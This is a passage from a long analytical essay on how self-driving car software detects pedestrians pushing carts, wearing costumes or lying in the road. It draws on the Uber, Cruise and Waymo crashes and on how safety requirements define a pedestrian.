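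After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block. It also removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018, the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before that time. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers knew well. Uber had also changed several things at once, including how the software combined the sensor data, so the simulation does not show which change mattered most.

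Herzberg might have survived if the software had been better at recognising her, if the Volvo system had been working, if the operator had been paying attention, or if the software had used the measurements it already had of her movement. Only the first of these would have required Uber to teach its system what a person with a bicycle looks like.

### Carts, prams and shopping trolleys

Detectors could have the same trouble with people pushing carts and prams as Uber's had with Herzberg, because they have to label a person and an object that move together. A detector may give the pair one label, two labels or a label that keeps changing. It might label a shopping trolley "other", and software with Uber's rules would then predict that the trolley would stay still.

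In *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset filmed from an e-scooter and a bicycle, annotators gave anyone pushing a vehicle a box labelled as a pedestrian, and gave the vehicle its own box. This could make tracking more robust, since a system might keep tracking the person even if the vehicle's label changed. But the two boxes overlap heavily, and many detectors discard overlapping boxes as duplicates, though often only when the labels match.

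If an automated car's software draws a box round only the adult pushing a pram, the planner could keep its distance from the adult but leave no room for the child. Suppose the front of the pram is a metre ahead of a father walking at 1.3 metres per second. The pram enters the road about 0.8 seconds before he does, and in that time a car at 30 mph travels 10 metres.

The Montréal dataset offers a rough comparison for carts. The best detector that Liu and colleagues tested did much worse on people pushing an empty wheelchair than on people pushing an occupied one. This is a reason for concern because an empty wheelchair is more like a cart. But the detector may have found these people and given them the wrong label, since the dataset has five separate labels involving wheelchairs.

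Other recent work includes prams without measuring how often a car would miss them. *Vision-based Perception System for Automated Delivery Robot-Pedestrians Interactions* (2025) describes software for pavement robots and shows it labelling both a pedestrian and the pushchair they are pushing. That is one scene. The precision of more than 85% that it reports is for pedestrians in general. *SearchAD* (2026) tests how well software can search large collections of driving images for rare objects, including pushchairs. A good search tool would help developers find more training examples, but success at searching says little about whether a detector would find the same pushchair from a moving car. (The dataset files pushchairs under "rideable" objects, alongside skateboards and toy cars, which is correct for the baby but not for the parent.)

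A test for this group should also measure how often the label changes during one crossing. Suppose a woman with a trolley takes five seconds to cross, the car's sensors record 50 frames, and two detectors each label her correctly in 40 of them, making both 80% accurate. The label changes at most twice if a detector makes its ten mistakes in a row, but it can change 20 times if the mistakes are spread out, and software like Uber's would restart her history at every change.

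### The July 2026 crash in Los Angeles

Human drivers hit people with carts too. Waymo said that at about 5.44 a.m. on 26 July 2026, a human-driven car struck a woman who was pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo robotaxi, which did not hit her (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). Police said that a woman was critically injured, and the cause was still under investigation.

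Waymo told the federal road-safety regulator that its car was driving itself when the other car crossed the double yellow lines and hit the Waymo's front left, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The pedestrian was seriously hurt, and one of the Waymo's two riders also went to hospital.

Local coverage was unclear about who was most badly injured. The news site MyNewsLA wrote in *Woman Critically Injured in Crash Involving Waymo Vehicle* (2026) that firefighters had responded to an initial report of a car hitting a pedestrian. The next day, in *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026), it cited police as saying that the critically injured person had been inside the Waymo. Someone may have mixed up the two people who went to hospital. The firefighters' call supports Waymo's claim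 that a car hit a pedestrian, but the cart detail and the order of the collisions come from Waymo.

We can't tell from the Los Angeles crash whether a Waymo in the other car's place would have stopped for the woman, or, from a single case, how often human drivers hit people with carts. In the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, a human-driven car also hit a woman first, but the robotaxi then hit her too. The Machine Record files the Los Angeles crash under Waymo as a collision with a serious injury, so anyone comparing companies by their crash records would need to read the descriptions to tell such cases apart.

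## People in costume: Halloween and inflatable dinosaurs

Unlike a bicycle or cart, which a detector may confuse with the person pushing it, a costume covers the person, so the sensors have to rely on whatever the fabric, cardboard or foil leaves exposed. Google and Waymo have published several accounts of how their cars handle this. But nobody appears to have published a miss rate for people in costume, and there seems to be no public record of an automated car hitting someone because of what they were wearing.

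### What a costume changes for each sensor

Suppose a man 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide puts on an inflatable Tyrannosaurus suit 2.2 metres tall and a metre wide. In a camera image he now has the outline of an animal, with a tail, tiny arms and no visible shoulders. Lidar should detect him more easily, because the suit has about two and a half times his area and would reflect roughly two and a half times as many laser pulses at the same distance. But he is harder to classify as a pedestrian, because he is now much bigger than a typical one. Radar waves pass largely through thin nylon and reflect from the man inside, so his measured speed should hardly change.

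Other costumes would cause different problems. The table lists those expected from how the sensors work, but nobody has measured them on a car.

| Costume | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable dinosaur | Animal outline, one flat colour | More points, unusual size | Little change |
| Painted cardboard boxes | Square outline, few visible joints | Flat panels, like a parcel or a cabinet | Somewhat weaker signal |
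| Long black cloak | Poor contrast at night | Possibly fewer points | Little change |
| Robot suit covered in foil | Glare from headlights | Foil may deflect pulses away from the sensor | Strong but erratic signal |

A cloak or a dinosaur suit also hides the legs. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, detectors missed more pedestrians when their legs were hidden. Those pedestrians wore ordinary clothes and were often partly hidden in other ways too, so a costume could have a smaller effect. The dinosaur's head also sits well above the wearer's, and if software that reads posture mistook it for the wearer's head, it would misjudge where the wearer was looking.

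### Google's costumed children

In October 2015, Google asked employees' children to "hang out around our parked cars" in their Halloween costumes. Google's post *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015), now hosted by Waymo, says this gave the sensors and software extra practice at recognising children of all shapes and sizes. Autoblog reported that dozens of children came. IndustryWeek described one as a papier-mâché Jupiter with legs and another as a Minecraft character made of spray-painted boxes.

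Google had a good reason to arrange this, because ordinary driving gave its cars little exposure to Halloween costumes. Korosec (2015) reported, in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, that the cars were covering 10,000 to 15,000 miles a week on public streets. That is only about 1,400 to 2,100 miles on an average day, and Halloween comes once a year. A few dozen costumes would also have added many new kinds of pedestrian to the data at once.

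The software had to give each child one of its four labels, which included "vehicle". A spokesman told IndustryWeek that with such data the car could tell from movement and basic shape that a child in a tall, pointed hat was a child and not a go-cart with a cone-shaped antenna. Mistaking the child for a go-cart would have been serious, because prediction software would forecast that a go-cart would keep moving along the road. The spokesman was describing the purpose of the training, and Google published no figures on how often its software mislabelled or missed the children before or after that training.

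The exercise also couldn't test braking, because the cars were parked. If the children stood about three metres away, each covered around a hundred times as many pixels as they would at 30 metres, where a moving car needs to detect them.

Google said that its cars drove more cautiously around children, "costumed or not". That caution depends on the software recognising a child, and a tall costume may make a nine-year-old the height of an adult. Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023) summarises internal documents that the news site The Intercept had obtained from Cruise, a rival robotaxi company. They indicated that Cruise knew its cars had trouble detecting children and might not take extra care near them. The reported problem concerned children in general, not only those in costume.

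### Dinosaurs on a corner and in simulation

In a 2019 Halloween post, Waymo showed camera video from Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes. The company gave the example of a car meeting a group of them who were dancing at a street corner. It said that the software can tell that something "strange" is happening, and that the car then drives with more care.

It is unclear what the system recognised. The software might have labelled the dancers as pedestrians and classed their movements as erratic, or it might have given every label a low confidence. It might also have had a separate check for unfamiliar objects. Such checks are hard to build. The most common one in Su and colleagues' tests caught at most 16% of unfamiliar images on three large collections of photographs. Waymo gave no speeds, distances or labels, and the dancers were on a corner, so the car may not have needed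 to avoid them. Waymo also said that trained drivers would be extra vigilant that week, so at least some of the cars still had people in them who could take over.

Waymo (2026) introduced a simulation model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that produces interactive 3D scenes. One of its sample scenes is "A pedestrian dressing up as a T-rex". The model produces both camera images and lidar data, and engineers can change a scene with a written instruction. This improves on waiting for real encounters at Halloween, because a developer can make the costumed pedestrian step off the kerb at any distance and speed without putting anyone at risk. It is also easy to score whether the car recognises the pedestrian, since the developer already knows that there is a person in the suit.

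Waymo did not publish how its driving software responded to the dinosaur. The simulated lidar data also needs checking against real costumes. Genie 3 learned mostly about appearance, from videos, and Waymo then trained its version to produce lidar output too. If Waymo had few real lidar recordings of inflatable suits, the simulated reflections may be wrong in ways a viewer would not notice. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar risk when training a network only on simulated wheelchair users made it worse at finding real ones.

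Waymo's Halloween publicity in 2026 included cars decorated as pumpkins. *Waymos Dressing Up For Halloween As Pumpkins* (Schwartz, 2026) shows them in a still from a video. The publicity was unrelated to detecting people in costume.

### Independent evidence

The closest independent test used reflective clothing and ordinary cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, tested the automatic emergency braking of three small SUVs on a pedestrian dummy at a crosswalk. The dummy wore reflective strips like those on construction workers' clothes. Two of the three models hit it in almost every scenario, though they often slowed down first, according to Government Technology (2025). Earlier research by the institute found that such systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made almost no difference on dark roads, according to Claims Journal's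 *IIHS* (2025).

Many parents put reflective tape on Halloween costumes to make children easier for drivers to see. The result may not apply to robotaxis, which have more sensors and different software, but it suggests that clothing can stop a car from braking properly even when the person's shape is ordinary.

A better-known story comes from the military. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, who heard it from Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a person detector to train it. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one held a fir tree in front of himself.

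The story is second-hand, the Marines were trying to fool the detector, and Scharre himself said that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. The system also only had to find people. A car that failed to recognise the Marines under the box could still stop for the box if its software braked for any solid object in the lane.

One possible remedy is to look for clothing instead of a human shape. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) describes a camera that identifies clothing by how strongly the fabric reflects different wavelengths of light. In several difficult scenes, it found people whom a standard detector, YOLOv5x, had missed. Ono chose those scenes as illustrations, so they cannot be used to estimate a miss rate. The method also sometimes detected only the clothing on the upper body and drew too small a box. It might detect someone in a cloak, but probably not a child inside painted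 cardboard.

Crash records do not isolate the effect of costumes either. Almost 30 pedestrians die on American roads on an average Halloween, according to federal figures reported by Autoblog. With nearly 5,000 pedestrian deaths a year, that is closer to double the daily average than to the near-tripling the article claims. Humans were driving in nearly all of these crashes, and the obvious explanation for the increase is that far more children than usual are out walking after dark. Austin had this in mind when it asked Cruise to keep its cars off the road from 5 to 9 pm on Halloween in 2023. WIRED's *As Robotaxis Hit City Streets, Local Officials Often Have Little Power* (2024) reports that the city wanted less traffic, whether a person or software was driving.

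Waymo says that up to June 2026 its cars had 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had. But Halloween is only one night a year, so the cars could be much worse at handling costumes without noticeably changing that figure. Individual crashes have not shown how well the cars handle costumes so far either. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, in which one of its cars struck a young pedestrian, but nothing connects that crash with a costume.

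### The woman, the wheelchair and the duck

Google's favourite example of an unexpected pedestrian was a woman who was not in costume. She was in an electric wheelchair, chasing a duck around the street with a broom, when one of Google's test cars came across her in Mountain View, California. The earliest published account appears to be Johnson (2014), *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*. Johnson wrote that the car was "apparently perplexed" and "stopped and refused to go farther".

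The story improved over the next fourteen months. Urmson (2015), in *How a driverless car sees the road*, a talk by the head of the project, said that the cars had been able to "slow down, and drive safely". In January 2016 his colleague John Krafcik told an industry conference that nobody had written any code for such a case but "the car knew what to do", as WardsAuto reported. In his version, the car waited for the road to clear and then drove on by itself. (IndustryWeek, meanwhile, had turned the duck into a flock of geese.)

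These accounts could all be true if the car stopped for a while and then continued. But Johnson also wrote that researchers had to take the wheel when Google's cars became bewildered and shut down, and it is unclear whether that happened here. This matters because a car that stays stopped has avoided a collision without determining how to proceed.

Either way, the car did better than the models in Treviranus's test, which all drove on. But the two situations were not equally hard. The woman with the broom was already going round in circles in the road, whereas Treviranus's friend was crossing an intersection, and a model could have predicted that she would move out of the way.

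### Slowing down without recognising

Google presented the car's response to the encounter as the result of a general strategy. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015*, another old Google post, says that if the software cannot confidently identify something or predict its behaviour, the car slows down to gather more information, and "when in doubt, our cars will stop". Waymo's *Top 5 questions about self driving cars in Austin* (2015) adds that Google preferred to give the car general abilities for detecting unfamiliar objects rather than teach it about specific cases. Google's engineers practised on a test track with props that included giant stuffed birds from a Halloween store.

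Recognising someone in a dinosaur costume as a person lets the software predict what they may do next. Slowing down makes that prediction less important, because the car can stop in a shorter distance. Suppose the brakes respond after half a second and then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 19.5 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 6.6 metres from 15 mph. If the person steps out 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits them at about 26 mph.

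For this to work, the software has to detect that something is there and register that it is unsure what it is. If it were 95% sure that the dinosaur was an advertising balloon, it would have no reason to slow down. The planner also has to respond to the uncertainty. Uber's software, for example, labelled Elaine Herzberg "other" and then assumed she was stationary.

Slowing down too often also causes problems. Urmson said that nobody would buy a car that kept braking at random in town. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team fixing problems found in Google's road tests, told Johnson that if a car always yields, "everybody will just stomp on you all day". Johnson also mentioned stranded passengers.

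The share of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how rare costumes are. Suppose a check flags 5% of ordinary pedestrians and 15% of costumed ones, roughly as the common check did on Su and colleagues' photographs. If one pedestrian in a thousand wears a costume, then among 100,000 pedestrians the check flags 15 people in costume and 4,995 in ordinary clothes, or 333 needless slowdowns for every useful one. On a Halloween street where half the pedestrians are in costume, three-quarters of the flags would be correct. But the check would still miss 85% of the costumed pedestrians, so improving it would help more than making the car respond more cautiously to its flags.

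Caution can also cause problems when many cars need help at once. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars normally ask a remote operator for guidance at a broken traffic light. When part of a city lost power, the requests overwhelmed the operators. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, said that the safeguard was counterproductive in that situation and that cars needed to be able to proceed without an answer when the extra caution was no longer appropriate.

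Halloween could cause a similar surge if cars requested help with every strange figure, since all the cars would encounter such figures on the same evening. Waymo could avoid this by lowering its cars' speed on residential streets that evening. The cars would then be safer even if they recognised no costumes, although trips through those streets would take longer.

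## People lying or fallen in the road

Someone lying in the road is harder to distinguish from the road surface than someone standing, because they rise so little above it. They may be drunk and asleep, or may have tripped or been knocked down by a vehicle. In the best-documented case, in San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi.

### Why a body on the ground is hard to detect

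Suppose a lidar two metres above the road fires pulses 0.2 degrees apart, vertically and horizontally, at a person 30 metres away. The person is 1.75 metres tall, half a metre wide and, when lying down, 25 centimetres thick. Treating the body as a plain block gives roughly these numbers of laser points:

| Position | Rows of points | Points per row | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standing | 16.7 | 4.8 | 80 |
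| Lying across the lane | 2.7 | 16.7 | 45 |
| Lying along the lane | 3.3 | 4.8 | 16 |

The person lying across the lane still produces more than half as many lidar points as the standing one, but those points fall in two or three rows just above the road. Lidar software commonly estimates where the road surface is and sets aside the points on it before looking for objects. If its estimate of the slope is off by half a degree, its estimate of the road's height 30 metres away is off by 26 centimetres, about the thickness of the body. Software set to ignore small bumps may therefore also ignore a person lying in the road.

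Lying down also changes a person's outline. A standing person is three or four times as tall as they are wide, while someone lying across the lane is seven times as wide as they are tall. If their feet point towards the car, the camera image shows mostly shoes. The nuScenes boxes marked as sitting or lying down probably include few people lying down, since most are likely to show people sitting on benches and steps.

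A person lying under a dark coat also looks much like an empty coat. Drivers often go over plastic bags and flattened boxes, and a car that braked hard for each one would risk being hit from behind. A developer could instead program the car not to drive over anything taller than its ground clearance, which is about 15 centimetres on many cars, however the software labels the object. That would protect the adult in the example if the software measured height to within 10 centimetres. It might not protect a toddler lying down, who may be no thicker than the clearance.

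A sleeping person stays still, so their motion is easy to predict. Even Uber's rule in Tempe, that objects labelled "other" do not move, would have been correct here. The difficulty is detecting the body early enough to stop. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 40 mph.

None of the detector tests in the earlier sections scored people lying down separately. The volunteers in Montréal and Graz sat, stood or walked, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared straight legs with bent ones. Results from security cameras would not transfer well to a car, because these cameras often film people from above. The body of someone lying in line with the camera spans about 3 degrees from head to foot when the camera is on a four-metre pole ten metres from their feet, but only 0.16 degrees when it is on a car, 1.5 metres up and 30 metres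 away.

A test with sensors at vehicle height would need to record the distance at which a detector first finds the body and does not lose it again, with the body lying both across the lane and along it, by day and at night. It would also need to include empty coats and bags, to measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily. Official test dummies are mostly upright, so a good score with them is little evidence that a car will detect someone lying in the road.

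### How often drivers hit people lying down

Japan has unusually good figures because its police classify these crashes separately. Of 895 fatal pedestrian crashes there in 2022, 109 (about one in eight) involved someone lying in the road, according to Unseen Japan's *Japan Struggles with Soaring Incidence of Intoxicated Roadside Sleepers*.

Okinawa has the worst record. Police there took 7,221 calls in 2019 about people sleeping on the street, which residents call *rojo-ne*, according to IBTimes UK, which cites the newspaper The Mainichi. Drivers hit 16 of these people that year and killed three. Okinawa Prefectural Police's *交通白書ダイジェスト* (2026), a digest of traffic statistics, lists totals of 605 crashes involving pedestrians and nine pedestrians killed in 2019.

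| Okinawa, 2019 | Crashes | Deaths | Deaths per 100 crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People asleep on the road | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| All other pedestrians | 589 | 6 | 1 |

If the two sources count in the same way, under 3% of the pedestrian crashes accounted for a third of the deaths. Three deaths are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but a large difference is to be expected. A car often throws a standing adult onto the bonnet, but it is likely to run over someone on the ground. Drivers may also brake late, or not at all, for a person lying down.

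The problem has not gone away. In 2025, crashes involving people lying in the road made up 3.2 times as large a share of all crashes in Okinawa as in Japan as a whole, the highest share of any prefecture. (The police define a pedestrian as someone walking or running on a road, then expressly add people who are working, playing, standing still or lying there. Few of the dataset builders were as thorough.)

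*Rojo-ne* also happens outside Okinawa, although the prefecture's police chief called it "a phenomenon unique to Okinawa". Asia News Network's *Traffic accidents rise involving drunk people asleep on Tokyo streets* (2022) reports that 13 people died this way in Tokyo in the first eleven months of 2022, up from seven in all of 2021. Ten of the 13 had been drinking. *令和７年４月末現在の交通死亡事故発生状況* (2025), a notice from Kawachinagano City in Osaka Prefecture, lists five such deaths in the first four months of 2025 and none in the same months of 2024. These figures probably cover the whole prefecture, since the notice compares its motorcycle deaths with those of another prefecture. The notice advises drivers to use their high beams and to slow down at night and in rain.

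These numbers do not apply to American cities, where drinking habits, street lighting and the number of people on foot all differ. They also leave out much of the danger, since a count of people asleep would probably not include someone knocked down by one car and then run over by another.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9.29 pm, a woman crossed 5th Street at Market Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

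Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their timelines. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | The robotaxi's response |
|---:|---|---|
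| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | Tracks her as a pedestrian and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Still tracks her correctly |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Holds its speed at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her forward | Loses track of her; the label comes and goes |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | Does not brake |
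| −0.3 | She is still on the ground | Labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | She is still on the ground | Brakes and steers right for "occupied space" |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Keeps braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Chooses to pull over |
| 1.83 | The car moves off and drags her, at up to 7.7 mph | Briefly detects her legs but does not track them |
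| 5.8 | The wheels are turning unequally | Diagnoses a fault and slows down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about six metres further on | None |

The evidence is detailed, but it comes from Cruise. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, and many pages about the software are blacked out in the public version of its analysis.

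Cruise was also slow to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials on 3 October. In those briefings, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, often over a poor internet connection, but did not point it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit for driverless cars three weeks later.

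### The missed warning

The robotaxi detected, labelled and tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. By 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi itself hit her, its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The first failure was in planning, because the planner checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not what would happen if they hit each other.

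Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking her through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He replies that some human drivers would have braked or swerved when they saw the impact. His stronger point is that a robotaxi will meet many dangers that other people create, and has to respond sensibly to most of them. He also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the way by the time it arrived.

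Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph, about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 8.4 metres to stop. Exponent may have had a reason that the redactions conceal.

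If the software had reacted only when she landed in the car's lane, it would have had almost no time to brake. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that moment would just have avoided her. If the command had come 0.2 seconds later, the car would have hit her at about 11 mph instead of 18.6 mph, assuming the same braking rate.

Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her and responded in two seconds would have had about 7.5 metres left and needed about 5 to stop. A driver who took three seconds, or who did not see the first impact, would not have braked in time.

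### How the software lost her

Once she was on the Nissan, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. Koopman writes that the car behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. When a tracker loses sight of a person, it usually predicts that they will carry on roughly as before, but this fails when a car has thrown them. The robotaxi would have done better to treat the area around her last known position as dangerous and slow down.

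The car eventually braked because its generic obstacle detection registered something in the road ahead, which the software treated as a possible vulnerable road user. Uber's software lacked this safeguard in practice. Here it worked without a stable classification of the object, but it triggered the brakes only a quarter of a second before the impact and slowed the car by just 0.5 mph.

Her position then caused a second problem, because a car's bonnet can hide someone lying close in front of it. Suppose a roof lidar is 1.9 metres above the road and 1.8 metres behind the front edge of a bonnet 0.9 metres high. The bonnet hides everything less than 25 centimetres tall within about 1.2 metres of the bumper. The lidar would detect a person standing there from the waist up, but would miss a person lying there. In San Francisco, the lidars could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent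 out towards the next lane. The collision detection system used the last tracked position to estimate where the impact had occurred, and placed her beside the car.

Accounts differ on whether she was lying on the road before the robotaxi ran over her. A remote operator recalled seeing her "flung onto hood of AV", and Koopman infers from this that she was at least partly on the robotaxi's bonnet first. Exponent studied the video frame by frame and concluded that she was face down on the road. The operator had watched a short clip of a confusing event and may have been thinking of the Nissan, whose bonnet she certainly landed on. Exponent's version is more likely, and it fits better with the lidars no longer detecting her.

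### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after some collisions and pull out of traffic after others. Pulling over can make sense because a stopped car can block an ambulance or cause another crash, and San Francisco had complained about robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. The software rated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it directed the car to pull over.

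The label did not affect this choice, because when responding to a collision the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user. An unknown object therefore got the same response as a pedestrian. The software's error was about her location.

A mistake in the map then made this error worse. The robotaxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though it had wrongly registered a side impact.

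The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for a person to intervene. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The car finally stopped because her body had made the wheels turn at different speeds, which the software classified as a mechanical fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

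Exponent acknowledges that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving, because it had tracked a pedestrian nearby and then lost track of her. That seems right, and it would not require the car to recognise a body underneath it, though it would leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor bumps.

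### What the recall changed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems. The company wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a fault in the software could arise when one of its cars hit someone who was "positioned low on the ground" ahead of it. By then, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had received two reports of crashes between Cruise cars and pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

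The update changed how the car responds after a collision. According to Cruise, a car with the new software would have remained stationary after the impact on 2 October instead of dragging the pedestrian. The recall notice describes no change to how the car detects people on the ground, tracks someone after another vehicle has hit them, or predicts that a nearby crash may throw someone into its lane.

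Cruise estimated, from past driving data and simulations, that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such crash by then was about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles and about 5% at one per 100 million. The crash therefore makes the higher rate more likely, although one crash is not enough to be sure.

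### The toddler in Noe Valley

*Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a San Francisco Chronicle report that a two-year-old girl fell in a crosswalk in front of a Waymo on the morning of Friday 28 August 2026. She was crossing Sanchez Street at Duncan Street with her father, Ben Fisher. He says that the car had been waiting at a stop sign and began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her pushchair and put himself between her and the car. It stopped about 13 feet (four metres) away, and no one was injured.

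Fisher believes his daughter "could have very easily been killed". Waymo says the car had stopped before he pushed the pushchair in front of it, and that its sensors had detected the pedestrians. Fisher also said that the car seemed to have detected them and was displaying its signal for yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the order of events within a second or two. A frightened parent is a poor judge of that, and Waymo has an interest in the answer. If the car stopped first, it responded correctly to a hard case, a small child who had just fallen. If it stopped for Fisher, the incident shows only that it can detect a man with a pushchair. A passenger also reported the incident to Waymo, but Maxwell does not give the passenger's account.

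The car's logs could settle the question, because they should record when it began to brake and when Fisher entered its path. They would also show whether the software still detected the girl after she fell. Waymo's statement that it detected the pedestrians would be true even if it had detected her only while she was standing. That earlier detection would still have been useful if the tracker kept her last position and the planner kept treating it as occupied. The woman in San Francisco had also been in plain view before she fell, but Cruise's software lost track of her during the two seconds when the Nissan carried and threw her. The girl in Noe Valley dropped to the ground where she stood, which is much easier to track.

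## Can a safety requirement say who counts as a pedestrian?

The two-year-old in Noe Valley was a pedestrian while she was walking and after she fell, so a safety rule about pedestrians ought to cover her in both positions. Suppose a regulator writes that "the system shall detect every pedestrian within 50 metres". An engineer could not test a car against this requirement until somebody had decided what "detect", "every", "within 50 metres" and "pedestrian" mean.

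### "Detect", "every" and "within 50 metres"

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues had to make these decisions when they wrote *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete safety argument for SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. They counted a pedestrian as detected if the software's box and the correct box shared at least half of the total area they covered. In one test image, the software drew its box around only part of a pedestrian. The boxes shared only 30% of that area, so the detection counted as a false alarm, although a car would have been right to brake.

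No one can guarantee that software will detect every pedestrian, so Borg and colleagues allowed it to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in up to 7% of images. That limit alone would allow the software to miss about one person in 14 for their whole crossing. They therefore also required that, in 99% of sequences of five images, the software miss a pedestrian at most once.

A test also has to include enough people. If a system detects all n people in a test, the highest miss rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from:

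(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

If a detector misses none of the 30 wheelchair users in a test, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 wheelchair users, also without a miss. Extra images of the same 30 people would not help much, because a detector that finds someone in one image will probably find them in the next.

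The distance is also a problem, because a person 50 metres away may be behind a wall. Tests usually deal with this by leaving out people who are mostly hidden or very small in the image. Feifel, Franke and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that the usual test on CityPersons, a set of street images, ignores anyone who is less than 65% visible. In one of their examples, this rule excluded somebody standing directly in front of the car.

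They propose counting misses of nearby people separately, and define "near" by the distance a car needs to stop:

d = 2 + 4 + v²/(2μg) + v × t

The first two terms are a margin and the distance from the car's rear axle to its front. At 30 km/h (v = 8.33 metres per second), with a slippery road (μ = 0.3), gravity g of 9.81 and a processing time t of 0.4 seconds, the answer is 22 metres after rounding up. Feifel and colleagues then converted this distance to a height in the image, 190 pixels, by assuming that a pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall. Shorter people have to be closer to the camera before they reach 190 pixels:

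| Person | Height | Distance at which they become "near" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standing adult | 1.7 m | 22 m |
| Wheelchair user | 1.3 m | 17 m |
| Small child | 1.0 m | 13 m |
| Adult lying across the lane | 0.25 m | 3 m |

If a detector missed a wheelchair user 20 metres ahead, this method would record the miss under "background". The rule does not mention wheelchairs or posture, but it gives less protection to anyone who is not a standing adult. Measuring the distance directly, for example with lidar, would avoid the problem.

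### Listing what a pedestrian looks like

One way to settle the last word is to write down the attributes of a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and notes that it excludes wheelchair users. Its suggested repair is to write "person" instead. That brings in wheelchair users, but also bus passengers and people at upstairs windows, and the car should not brake for them. (Laws and datasets disagree about the boundary too.)

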